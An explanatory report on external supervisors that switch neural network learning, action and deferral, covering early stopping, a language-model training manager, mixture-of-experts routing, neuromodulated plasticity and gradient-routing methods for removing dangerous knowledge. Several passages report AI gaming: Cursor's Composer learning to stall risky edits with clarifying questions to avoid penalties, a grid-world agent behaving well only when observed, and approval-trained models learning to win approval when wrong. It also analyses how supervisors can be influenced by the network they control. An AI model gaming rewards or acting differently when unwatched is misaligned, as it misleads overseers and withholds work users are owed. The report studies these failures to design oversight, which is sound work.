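# External control of when neural networks learn or act

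## What a separate supervisor can switch in a neural network

In external control, a separate supervisor determines when a neural network learns, when it acts and when it passes a case to someone else. The supervisor may be a rule a few lines long, a larger program, a second neural network or a person. The network it controls is called the controlled network. An engineer who halts a training run once the results stop improving is a supervisor, and so is a circuit that cuts the power to a robot arm when somebody steps too close.

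Most control of this kind is too routine to have a name. It becomes a design problem when a developer wants a system to keep learning after release, because someone or something must then decide, perhaps many times a day, which experiences should change the network.

### Weights, losses and policies

A neural network consists of simple units and the connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the outputs become useful. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news publication Transformer, equates learning with updating the weights. This definition is practical but narrow, since it excludes a system that only looks things up in stored notes.

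Training needs a measure of error, and that measure is the loss: a number that is high when the network's outputs are far from the right ones. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, write the aim of training as

θ* = arg min E[ L( f_θ(x_in), x_tar ) ]

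The goal of training is to find the weights θ that minimize the average loss L over the data, where L measures how far the network's output for an input is from the target for that input. A gradient update is one small step towards this goal. The training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight that way: θ ← θ − η∇L. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Inference is using the network to produce an output from an input without changing the weights.

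A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The network tries actions and receives a score, called a reward, for each one, and the updates make high-scoring actions more likely. Dupoux and colleagues give the standard objective, J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], which is the expected sum of rewards r over time, with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

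### Who decides at present

Engineers usually decide when a neural network moves from one phase of training to the next. They also collect the data, choose the loss and watch the training curves. A large language model goes through a very long phase of next-word prediction and then a separate phase of reinforcement learning from human ratings, in an order that people fixed beforehand. Dupoux and colleagues describe this as outsourcing learning to human experts, and add that a deployed model learns essentially nothing.

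The weights of most models stay frozen after release. Praising a chatbot's answer does not change its weights, according to Transformer, and a chatbot that seems to remember its user is looking up earlier conversations in a separate database. One reason to freeze the weights is that new training tends to overwrite what a network has already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is that hostile users could steer a model that updated itself on every piece of feedback.

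Another reason is the loss of certification, which may be the hardest to overcome. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on models that update their own weights after release, identifies this loss as the main constraint on such learning. A released model accumulates benchmark results, reports from red teams (people who deliberately try to make it misbehave), integration tests and sometimes an external sign-off. All of this evidence applies to one exact set of weights, so if the weights change, it no longer describes the model in use.

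Some companies update their models quickly. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the company takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and gather the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor's larger coding model, Composer, can change as often as every five hours. Even at this pace, the company deploys an updated model only if its own evaluations find no significant regression. By then the learning has already happened in a copy of the model, and the evaluations determine whether that copy replaces the version in use.

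Fixed rules already do some of the work for engineers too. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) ended each training run after 150 passes through the data, or earlier if the error on a separate validation set had not improved for more than fifteen passes. Stopping on validation error in this way is called early stopping. It uses one measurement to trigger one signal, and no engineer has to monitor the run.

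### A rule from telemetry to control signal

Early stopping has all the parts of external control. In general, the supervisor follows a rule π(a|s), where s is the telemetry (the measurements the supervisor reads, such as prediction error, uncertainty or a sensor value) and a is the control signal ("update", "freeze", "act", "stop" or "defer"). The notation deliberately matches that of the network's own policy, but the inputs and outputs differ. A robot's policy turns camera images into movements, while its supervisor uses a few numbers about how the robot and its network are doing to set a switch.

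Dupoux and colleagues propose a supervisor of this form, System M, for what they call meta-control, though it exists only as a design. It reads low-dimensional summaries and opens or closes the paths along which data flow, without handling the raw images or motor commands itself. A supervisor is hard-wired if its rule is a fixed table, and a meta-controller if its rule is learned through training.

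A gate is where the supervisor's signal takes effect, by letting something through, blocking it or scaling it. "Update" and "freeze" operate a learning gate between the computed gradient and the weights. "Act" and "stop" operate an action gate between the network's output and the world. "Defer" sends the case to another decision-maker, human or machine, whose answer replaces the network's.

These three kinds of control are independent. A deployed chatbot can act but has learning switched off. During its first phase of training, a language model updates constantly without acting on anyone. An engineer can stop a robot and still let its network train on yesterday's recordings. Deferral differs from stopping because somebody still has to produce an answer, which takes that person time, and they make errors at their own rate. A full control signal therefore has three entries, one each for learning,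 action and deferral, and a word like "freeze" is shorthand for just one of them.

In *AI Training Manager*, Rao and Advani (2026) put a commercial language model, GPT-5.4, in charge of another network's training settings. The controlled network was a small text model, which they deliberately trained on only 2,000 children's stories so that it would memorise them instead of generalising. Before each scheduled evaluation, GPT-5.4 received the current losses, recent evaluations, the current settings, and a record of its own earlier interventions and their results. It could then change the learning rate, two settings that discourage memorisation, and the weight of a secondary task. It could not change the network's weights, which the ordinary training program continued to update. A second, deterministic program checked every proposed change against an absolute range and a maximum step size.

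Over three runs the manager received 57 requests. It intervened 9 times, answered "do nothing" 46 times, and twice gave an invalid reply, which the system treated as "do nothing". The final validation loss was 0.90, against 1.97 for the same flawed recipe without the manager and 0.66 for a network trained on ten times as many stories. Rao and Advani concede that plain early stopping could also have limited the damage, so the result is weak evidence that such an elaborate supervisor is worth having. It does show that the loop can run with a supervisor that only scales the learning and never writes weights directly.

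### Control signals and rewards

A reward is a score for an outcome and, unlike a control signal, does not switch anything. Newcomers often confuse the two because both are numbers that come from outside the network and affect its behaviour. Two ways of keeping a code editor from pestering its users illustrate the difference.

The first belongs to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. Jain recounts that an outside programmer, Parth Thakkar, found in 2022 that Copilot ran a small separate model, a logistic regression with eleven input features such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. The model's score operated an action gate every time, and if it fell below 15%, the editor showed nothing. The model's exact prediction target is not public, but Jain guesses that it was the chance of acceptance.

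Cursor wanted the same restraint without the filter, so it trained the Tab model itself to keep quiet. In Jain's simplified version an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25%. A model that maximises reward will therefore show a suggestion above that point and withhold it below. The same arithmetic works for any threshold τ: pay 1 − τ for an acceptance and −τ for a rejection, and the average comes to p − τ.

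The two products may look alike to users, but removing Copilot's filter makes the hidden suggestions appear at the next keystroke, while removing Cursor's reward after training has no effect because the reward has already changed the model's weights. An engineer can move the filter's threshold by editing one number. To move the trained model's threshold, the company has to train the model again and then check whether the threshold moved.

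Jain rejected a filter because the Tab model already contained a rich representation of the code, which a filter with eleven features cannot match. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. A separate supervisor often has less information than the model it controls. But rewards have a characteristic failure too, which is that a model can learn to defer just to avoid a bad score. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made. Without any signal to defer, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since code it never wrote could not count against it. Jackson and colleagues report that editing rates fell until the company noticed and changed the reward.

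In the arithmetic of training the two quantities sit close together. The simplest method of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, moves the weights in proportion to the reward R for the action taken. With a learning gate g, which runs from 0 (shut) to 1 (open), the step becomes

θ ← θ + g · η · R · ∇log π(a|s)

Both g and R multiply the step, so a reward of zero stops this particular update just as a shut gate would. R also represents a judgement of the action, making it more likely when R is positive and less likely when R is negative. The gate represents no such judgement, and when g = 0 the network learns nothing, whatever the value of R.

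Neuroscientists make the same distinction. *Functions of Learning Rate in Adaptive Reward Learning* separates the prediction error, the gap between what the brain predicted and what it observed, from the learning rate, which is how much that error changes the next prediction. A control signal over learning acts on the rate, whereas rewards are an input to the error.

A supervisor may read rewards as telemetry, or even rewrite the reward function, while control signals and rewards remain distinct. In a second experiment, with a simulated robot arm that kept hitting obstacles, Rao and Advani's manager raised the penalty for collisions from 1 to 10. The instruction to change the penalty was the control signal, and the penalty itself remained a reward.

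### Four tests of separateness

Many components inside and around neural networks switch something, and many of them are called "gates" or "controllers". This report uses four tests to decide whether such a component is separate enough to count as a supervisor. The tests are a working tool, not an established standard.

1. Ownership: the supervisor has parameters or rules of its own, which an engineer could copy out or replace without altering the rest of the network.
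2. Training: the supervisor did not get its rule by minimising the controlled network's loss.
3. Information: the supervisor has information that the controlled network did not produce. An input that both of them receive counts for little.
4. Override: no output of the controlled network can cancel the signal or route around it.

The training test matters because if a gate and a network share one loss, gradient descent will move the gate in whatever direction lowers that loss. A gate meant to block an output that lowers the loss will therefore tend to open. The information test is needed because a supervisor that reads only the network's stated confidence cannot detect when the network is confidently wrong.

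A network with no path to the switch can still influence it through the telemetry, if the telemetry consists of values the network computes. A failure on the information test therefore weakens a pass on the override test.

Rao and Advani's manager shows that a supervisor can meet the four tests to different degrees. It has its own weights and instructions, and the company behind it trained it long before the experiment and for other purposes. The small text model has no way to block a new learning rate. The manager's information comes partly from the text model and partly from outside, because the validation loss compares the model's outputs with stories that were never part of its training. The tests don't measure how well a supervisor works, so a thermostat that misreads a room's temperature because it is on the wrong wall would still pass all four.

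### Hard cases

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is where many students first meet the word "gate". It reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory cell from step to step, and three gates regulate what enters the cell, what stays and what leaves. In the version that Greff and colleagues tested, the input gate is

iₜ = σ( W xₜ + R yₜ₋₁ + p ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + b )

where xₜ is the current input, yₜ₋₁ the layer's previous output, cₜ₋₁ the previous content of the cell, and σ a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. W, R, p and b are the gate's own weights, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The new content of the cell is the candidate input times the input gate, plus the old content times the forget gate. When the input and output gates are both closed, as *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes for the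 simpler design without a forget gate, the content stays trapped in the cell and affects nothing outside it.

The forget gate narrowly meets the ownership criterion but fails all the others. The training program adjusts it by the same gradients as the rest of the network, its only inputs are the shared input and the network's own state, and no boundary separates it from the network across which an override could take place. Greff and colleagues compared eight altered designs in 5,400 runs and found the forget gate to be among the most critical components, which fits a part of the network better than a separate supervisor. The gate regulates activity and does not change the weights, so it is not a learning gate either.

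It is harder to say whether the router in a mixture-of-experts model counts as a separate supervisor. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, classes most of the leading open language models of 2026 as mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and the router sends every token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. The most straightforward router, according to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), scores the experts using only the hidden state, the network's internal representation of the token at that layer, and picks those with the highest scores. The router has its own weights, but they are trained on the main loss, and all of its input comes from the network. Still, it does more switching than the LSTM's gate does. An expert that receives no tokens receives no gradient either, so the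 router determines which experts learn as well as which ones run.

Left alone, routers tend to favour a few experts and starve the others. The older remedy adds a penalty to the main loss, L = L_main + αL_balance, and so keeps the router inside the network's training. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) moved the correction outside. Every expert gets a bias, a number that the layer adds to its score at the moment of selection, and after each training step a rule adjusts it:

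bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(1/E − ℓᵢ)

E is the number of experts, ℓᵢ is the share of selections that went to expert i, and u is a small fixed step. The rule lowers the bias of an overused expert and raises the bias of an underused one. No gradient reaches the bias, so the rule acts as a small hard-wired supervisor inside the network. It has its own measurements, though these are only counts of the router's choices.

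The network can delay the bias's effect but cannot override it, because the router's scores lie between 0 and 1 and a gap of 1 between two experts' biases outweighs any difference in their scores. Hernanz measured such a delay in small models trained with Muon, a recent optimisation method. The inputs to the first layer with experts gave all tokens a shared preference for the same experts. The bias needed hundreds of steps to cancel that preference, and in the meantime the busiest expert handled on average four to seven times its fair share.

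Developers have made routing more separate from the rest of the network when it caused problems. DeepSeek-V4 assigns tokens to experts in its first three mixture-of-experts layers by a hash, a fixed formula applied to the token's identity number, so the choice isn't learned at all. MiMo-V2.6's developers froze its router during reinforcement learning after the busiest expert in one layer had reached 16 times its fair share. A frozen router still uses a rule learned from the network's loss, but further training doesn't change that rule.

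Dopamine is harder to classify, partly because the science is unsettled. In the textbook account, the dopamine neurons of the midbrain broadcast a reward prediction error. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, a review, describes part of the circuit, in which neighbouring inhibitory neurons represent the expected reward and their input to the dopamine neurons subtracts it from the reward received. On this account, dopamine would be a score rather than a control signal. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue instead that dopamine sets the rate of learning. In mice learning to associate a cue with a later reward, an animal's early dopamine responses correlated with how its learned behaviour emerged, but not with the emergence of a value signal for the cue. Artificial changes to dopamine also produced several effects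 that do not fit value learning. If dopamine does set the rate, it works as a biological learning gate.

The dopamine system is only partly separate as a supervisor. Dopamine neurons are a distinct population, so it is fairly clear which neurons belong to the supervisor. The training test hardly applies, because nobody can write down the brain's loss function. The neurons also take input from many other brain regions, which gives them information that any one learning circuit lacks but also lets those regions influence the signal.

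A rule-based safety switch can pass all four tests. Suppose a program cuts the power to a robot arm whenever a person comes within a metre. The switch passes if it has its own distance sensor and a direct line to the power supply. If the designer saves money by leaving out the sensor and having the arm's own vision network report the distance, the same rule fails the information test, because the switch won't work when the network overlooks the person. The program that checks the training manager's proposals lies between these two versions. It can block any change outside the permitted range, whatever the manager's reasoning, but it cannot judge whether a change inside the range is a good idea.

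The main strength of a human approver is having information the network lacks. A programmer who presses Tab to accept an edit knows what she is trying to build, and Jain points out that even a model with perfect knowledge and reasoning would sometimes be unable to tell what the user will do next. Human approval passes the override test because the model cannot press the key for her, but the model can still learn to influence her decisions. Cursor's Tab model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on which suggestions people accept, so it gradually adapts to its approvers. Cursor wants this in a code editor. It is more worrying when the supervisor is there to catch errors, because a network trained on approval gets better at winning approval, which it may do even when its actions are wrong.

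At the other extreme, a single model both produces suggestions and determines when to withhold them, as Tab does after its training with rewards. It may withhold them at sensible times, perhaps more so than a crude filter would. But the same weights produce both behaviours, the same reward shaped them, and the next update can change them both, so engineers have no separate component to inspect or replace.

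In the table, "yes" means that the component passes the test in its usual form.

| Case | What it switches | Own rules or parameters | Free of the network's loss | Outside information | Safe from override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate in an LSTM | Internal activity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mixture-of-experts router | Which experts run and learn | Yes | No | No | No |
| Balancing bias on the router | The router's selection | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
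| Dopamine | Learning rate (disputed) | Yes | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Rule-based safety switch | Action | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its own sensor | Yes, with its own line to the power |
| Person approving actions | Action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the network learns to win approval |
| Model that declines by itself | Its own output | No | No | No | No |

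## How a control signal turns learning on and off

Several artificial learning gates copy the three-factor rule, a neuroscience model of when a synapse (the connection between two neurons) strengthens or weakens.

### The three-factor rule

An older theory, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, needs only two factors. A synapse changes when the sending and receiving neurons are active at about the same time. But neurons are active together constantly, and most of these coincidences are not worth storing. Timing is also a problem, because a neuron's impulse lasts milliseconds while the outcome of an action may take a second or more to arrive.

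The three-factor rule adds a modulating signal that must also be present. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write it as two equations:

de/dt = η · x_j · g(y_i) − e/τ

dw/dt = e · M(t)

Here x_j is the activity of the sending neuron, and g(y_i) depends on the state of the receiving neuron. Their product creates a temporary mark at the synapse, the eligibility trace e, which fades at a rate set by τ. The synapse's weight w changes only when the third factor, M, is nonzero while the trace lasts.

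M therefore controls learning, and multiplying by M is the gate. A larger M makes the synapse change faster, and a negative M reverses the change, so a synapse that would have grown stronger grows weaker. Because M can reverse the change, it resembles a reward more than a plain gate, and one of the candidates for M that Gerstner and colleagues list is the reward minus the expected reward. Others are surprise and novelty.

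M is not set separately for each neuron. Chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin spread over large regions of the brain, so one signal reaches many synapses at once. Only synapses with recent joint activity have a trace, so a supervisor can broadcast a single number and still change a small, well-chosen set of connections. *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023) applies the rule to robot control and uses a regional third factor instead of one for the whole network.

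The trace has to last for the right length of time. Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and succeeds on the third attempt, each attempt taking about a second. If the trace fades much faster than that, the baby learns nothing because the milk arrives too late. If it fades much more slowly, the two failed movements gain almost as much strength as the successful one. The theory therefore predicted traces of roughly 0.2 to 2 seconds. Experimenters found direct evidence for traces on the scale of seconds only in the mid-2010s, in the striatum, the cortex and the hippocampus.

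### Backpropamine

Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, put a third factor into artificial networks and trained it by gradient descent. Each connection in their networks has a fixed weight w and a plastic part, Hebb, which starts every episode at zero. The connection's total strength is w + α·Hebb, where α sets how much the plastic part counts. During an episode the plastic part follows the rule

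Hebb(t+1) = Clip( Hebb(t) + M(t) · x_i(t−1) · x_j(t) )

where x_i is the output of the sending neuron, x_j that of the receiving neuron, and Clip keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose x_i is 0.8 and x_j is 0.5, so that their product is 0.4. With M = 0 nothing changes, however active the neurons are. With M = 0.5 the plastic part gains 0.2, and with M = −0.5 it loses 0.2. If α is 0.3, a gain of 0.2 raises the total strength of the connection by 0.06.

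A delayed variant adds the eligibility trace E:

E(t+1) = (1 − η) · E(t) + η · x_i(t−1) · x_j(t)

Hebb(t+1) = Clip( Hebb(t) + M(t) · E(t) )

If η = 0.5 and the same two neurons are active together once, the trace rises to 0.2 and then halves at every step. A signal of M = 0.5 adds 0.1 to the plastic part if it arrives while the trace is at 0.2, 0.05 if it arrives one step later, and almost nothing if it arrives ten steps later.

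The network learns at two speeds. Within an episode, M controls how the plastic parts change. Between episodes, gradient descent adjusts the fixed weights, the α values and the weights that produce M, so that the network does better over whole episodes. The network therefore learns the rule for switching plasticity through training.

Miconi and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, each episode introduced four random patterns, one of which was an unidentified target. The network saw two patterns at a time and reported whether the target was among them, receiving a reward of 1 or −1 after each answer. It had about fifteen tries per episode. Networks with modulated plasticity learned the task, but ordinary recurrent networks and networks whose plasticity was always on did not. The second task was a maze with an invisible reward that stayed in one place throughout an episode.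 Modulated networks again did better than unmodulated ones.

The gains were much smaller on the third task, predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Performance was measured by perplexity, where lower is better. A standard LSTM scored 104.26, an LSTM with unmodulated plasticity 103.80, and one with delayed modulation 102.48. The simpler modulation without a trace scored 102.65, which is not significantly worse. In a larger model, modulated plasticity lowered perplexity from 62.48 to 61.44. Language models have since moved from LSTMs to transformers, so these scores now matter less than the finding that gradient descent can train a switch for plasticity.

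Backpropamine has a real learning gate, unlike an LSTM, but it hardly has a supervisor. The gating signal M is an output of the same network whose learning it controls. The weights leading into M might just pass the ownership test, but they serve the same training objective as all the others, and M depends only on the network's own activity. The question of override does not arise, because the network itself produces the signal. The rule was also hard to read, even though M is a single number. When Miconi and colleagues plotted M over several trials, it responded to reward in a complicated way that varied with time.

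### ANML and the second network

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Continually Learn*, moved the switch into a second network. Their target was catastrophic forgetting, and they called the method ANML, for "A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning algorithm". A prediction network classifies images. A neuromodulatory network of similar size receives the same image and puts out a number between 0 and 1 for every value that enters the prediction network's final layer. *Meta-Learning with Sparse Experience Replay for Lifelong Language Learning* (2020), which adapts the method to language tasks, gives the arrangement in one line:

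f(x) = g( e(x) · h(x) )

Here e stands for the lower layers of the prediction network, h for the neuromodulatory network, g for the final layer, and the dot for entry-by-entry multiplication.

This gate acts on activity, like the gates in an LSTM. It also controls learning, because the gradient for a weight in the final layer equals the error at the output times the activity arriving through that weight. With an activity of 0.8 and an error of 0.5, the gradient is 0.4. A gate value of 0.1 cuts the activity to 0.08 and, for the same error, the gradient to 0.04. A gate value of 0 makes the gradient 0, so the weight doesn't change, however large the error is. The second network therefore determines which weights can change for each image.

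Beaulieu and colleagues considered it a mistake to control only the learning rate. An agent could keep its chess and cycling skills in separate sets of weights, so that practising one never damages the other, but it would still do both badly if both sets sent commands to the muscles at once. Gating the activity prevents this interference too. However, activity and learning stay tied together, so the gate cannot let a neuron contribute fully to an answer while protecting the weights that carry its contribution.

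Training the gate requires a signal that reflects forgetting, which two nested loops provide. In the inner loop, a copy of the prediction network learns one class of handwritten character through 20 updates. The training program then measures the copy's error on that character and on 64 images drawn at random from all the training characters. In the outer loop, the program backpropagates this error through all 20 updates and adjusts both the neuromodulatory network and the prediction network's starting weights. Beaulieu and colleagues repeated this cycle 20,000 times.

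For the test, the researchers froze the neuromodulatory network and trained the prediction network on up to 600 new characters in sequence, with 15 images of each and no return to earlier ones. After 9,000 updates, ANML recognised 63.8% of images it had never seen. The previous best method, OML, which also learns how to learn but has no gating network, reached 18.2%, or 44.2% in a version that adjusts only its last layer. When ANML received the same training images in shuffled order, which removes most of the forgetting problem, it reached 71%. Learning the characters in sequence therefore reduced its accuracy by only about a tenth.

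ANML and OML differ in more than the gate, so the gate may not account for the whole gap between them. ANML's use of few neurons per input probably doesn't explain the gap. Networks with such sparse activity tend to forget less, and ANML's gate reduced the share of active neurons from about 53% to 6%, but OML used even fewer, about 4%, and forgot far more.

ANML's gate passes the ownership and override tests because it has its own weights and its only input is the image, so no output of the prediction network can reach it. However, it has no outside information, and it fails the training test because its training error comes from the network it controls. This failure is milder than in an LSTM. The outer loop measures the error that remains after learning, on old characters as well as the new one, so training does not simply push the gate open whenever that would lower the error on the current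 image.

### Gradient routing and its successors

A developer who already knows which knowledge belongs where can set the gate directly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, attach a mask to each piece of training data, and the mask determines which parts of the network learn from it. The network still produces its output in the normal way. The change comes in the backward pass, where the training program works out the gradients from the output back towards the input. The gradient at a point v is ordinarily a sum of contributions from all the points u that v feeds into. Gradient routing multiplies each contribution by a number α chosen for that piece of data:

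grad(v) = Σ α(v,u) · grad(u) · ∂u/∂v

With every α at 1 this is standard training, and an α of 0 blocks the path. The core of the program is one line:

x = mask * act + (1 − mask) * act.detach()

The two terms always add up to the original activation, act, so the mask does not affect the output. Because detach() stops gradients, they can flow back to earlier layers only through the share of the activation given by the mask.

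In a first demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and redraw them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and the digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16, and added a penalty that favours small values. They then trained a fresh decoder on the bottom 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Training a network on only one set of digits does not produce this separation, because the network still encodes the other set quite well.

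The practical aim is to gather dangerous knowledge in one region of a network and then delete it. Cloud and colleagues tried this with a language model of 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words and word pieces connected with virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The deletion at first damaged the model's predictions on general text more than on biology text, so they repaired the model with a short round of general training. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training on two virology examples. The loss on biology text stayed 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Leaving the 20 routed words and word pieces out of the measurement barely changed the biology figure (0.171), so the deletion had removed more than the model's knowledge of those words.

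Cloud and colleagues attribute the wider effect to "absorption", in which a region that learns from labelled examples also becomes useful for related unlabelled ones. Because the region already lowers the error on those examples, little error remains for the rest of the network to learn from. This gives routing an advantage over filtering dangerous documents out of the training data, since the whole network learns from any that the filter misses. In an experiment with children's stories, where the aim was to remove knowledge of forests and trees, routing removed more than filtering did whenever some of the labels were missing. Routing also made the model worse at the remaining stories, and this effect grew as they routed more data.

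Routing can also help when a reward is unreliable. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to walk to a diamond and avoid a ghost. The trainer could see only in some episodes which one the agent reached, and the agent's input included whether the trainer could see. An agent trained on reward in the ordinary way avoided ghosts when observed but went to nearby ghosts when unobserved. With routing, the observed episodes trained separate diamond and ghost modules, and the researchers then switched off the ghost module. At 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as the alternatives with six times as much. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is very simple, and the method works only if the remaining module behaves sensibly on its own.

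Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method under the name Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. The earlier version blocks gradients at the neurons, which also distorts the gradients for everything further back and leaves some weights in the supposedly protected part open to change. SGTM first calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. For a model meant to lose its biology, the gate has three settings:

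| Training text | Intervention | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Set the gradients of the general weights to zero | Biology weights only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Switch the biology weights off while the model reads the text | General weights only |
| Uncertain | None | Both |

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia in this way and then set the biology weights to zero. At any given level of general ability, the model knew less biology than one trained without the biology articles, and less even than one trained without the medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well. SGTM slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. The removal was also hard to undo. Restoring the biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the more strictly filtered model, compared with 13 million after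 a conventional method that suppresses knowledge after training.

Less information leaked from unlabelled text into the general weights as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the leading language models are thousands of times larger, so the trend can't safely be extrapolated to them. Two related methods from 2025 apply the idea to other problems. According to Shilov and colleagues, Ghosal and colleagues confine the memorisation of specific examples to chosen neurons. Schoepf and colleagues add new neurons after training and move unwanted knowledge into them.

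These masks come closer to a separate supervisor than any other learning gate described so far. The developer sets the rule, no gradient from the network's loss reaches it, and the labels add information that the network did not produce and cannot change. The method therefore depends on the labels, which are often poor. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

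### Gates that open for a while

ANML's gate and the routing masks respond to each input separately, so learning can switch on and off from one example to the next. Ran (2026), in *Learning Beyond Optimization*, proposes a gate that opens for a limited period and then shuts. His model is a small simulated network without any task, data or loss. The supervisor is a fixed set of rules that watches the network's activity for signs of trouble. It calculates a "badness" score B, which is high when the activity has slowed down and has also failed to settle into a stable pattern. Stress, Z, is a running average of this score:

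Z(t+1) = (1 − λ) · Z(t) + λ · B(t)

When λ is small, the stress rises noticeably only after a long run of bad moments.

1. If the gate is armed and stress rises above an upper threshold, Z_on, the gate opens.
2. It stays open for a set number of steps, the commit window, during which the weights move a little at each step towards a target calculated from recent activity.
3. It closes, and a refractory period prevents it from reopening at once.
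4. It becomes armed again only after stress has fallen below a lower threshold, Z_off.

The gap between the thresholds keeps learning from switching on and off rapidly. With a single threshold at 0.6, stress that wavered between 0.59 and 0.61 would start and stop learning at nearly every step, and the network would never get a settled period in which to test its new weights. With Z_on at 0.6 and Z_off at 0.4, the same wavering opens the gate only once. The gate cannot normally open again until stress has fallen below 0.4, and small fluctuations will not take it that low. This arrangement, called hysteresis, works as long as the gap is wider than the noise.

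A second threshold is especially useful here because learning itself raises the stress. For every step with the gate open, Ran adds to the badness a fixed amount, called "rent", and an amount that grows with the size of the weight change. With a single threshold, these additions could keep stress above it and hold the gate open. Other rules cover cases where learning doesn't help. The gate closes early if stress has not dropped after a set delay, and the system may then try a few shorter windows. If stress stays high for a very long time, an override opens the gate even when it is not armed.

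In the simulation, the overall strength of the connections stayed level for long stretches and shifted in short bursts. When Ran left plasticity on all the time, the network remained stable but its weights drifted continuously. He also aligned the records of many gate openings and found that stress typically peaked around the opening and fell over the next few hundred steps. This fall may not be due to learning, because the gate opens when stress is high, and a fluctuating quantity that is unusually high tends to fall afterwards anyway. A run in which the gate opened but the weights stayed fixed would show whether stress falls in the same way without learning.

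The model has no task, so it can't show that learning in bursts gives better results. All its telemetry also comes from the network it controls. But the timing rules don't depend on this measure of stress, so a designer could keep them and feed the gate prediction error or surprise instead.

### Correcting a training run

Several parts of the training manager, the language model that adjusts another network's training settings, deal with the same timing problems. Rao and Advani split the work between two models. GPT-5.4 assesses the run, chooses an intervention and records what it expects to happen. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini only converts this choice into a fixed format for the deterministic checking program. Training continues while the models work, so the trainer discards answers that arrive too late and rechecks an intervention's conditions before applying it.

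Rao and Advani's main experiment with the simulated robot arm tested whether one manager could correct opposite faults in training. The arm had to reach a target without touching an obstacle. They made the training recipe worse in two ways. An aggressive version combined large updates and a lot of random exploration with a weak penalty for collisions, and a conservative version did the reverse. With the same instructions in both cases, the manager raised the share of safe successes from 12% to 76% under the aggressive recipe and from 41% to 71% under the conservative one. A recipe with neither fault reached 70% without the manager.

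The policy's learning rate started at 0.003 in the aggressive version and 0.00003 in the conservative one, a hundredfold difference. The manager's interventions brought both into nearly the same range, from about 0.0002 to 0.00095, which includes the healthy value of 0.0003. The conservative runs learned to reach the target even though their collision penalty remained at least five times the healthy one.

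The manager intervened after 86 of 144 requests, far more often than with the text model. Rao and Advani compared the expectations it had recorded beforehand with what followed, and found that 64 of the 86 came true in full and 21 in part. They warn against reading this as a measure of accuracy, because one intervention often changed several settings and the outcomes overlap.

In a further run, the manager had no record of its earlier interventions. It intervened at all 24 opportunities, compared with an average of 14 when it had the record. It kept reducing exploration and raising the collision penalty before the previous change had time to work, and safe successes ended at 66%. Ran's refractory period prevents this kind of overcorrection by rule, whereas the manager relies on the record to avoid it. One run is too little to establish how much the record matters, but its absence plausibly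 led to the overcorrection.

All the main results come from three runs per condition, with faults that Rao and Advani deliberately introduced. They did not compare the manager with a controller written for these faults, which they expect would be simpler, cheaper and probably more reliable where the fault is known in advance. A general supervisor might be worth using in large training runs, where many things can go wrong together, but they have not yet tested this.

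### When control is worth its cost

Controlling learning costs something in every one of these designs, be it extra computation, a second network to train or a period of worse performance. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, calculate how much control is worth having. They add up performance over the whole of training and subtract the cost of control:

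V = ∫ γᵗ · [ k · P(t) − C(g(t)) ] dt

P(t) is performance at time t, and k converts it into units of reward. C is the cost of the control signal g, and γ is the discount factor. The best control signal is the course of g over all of training that makes V as large as possible.

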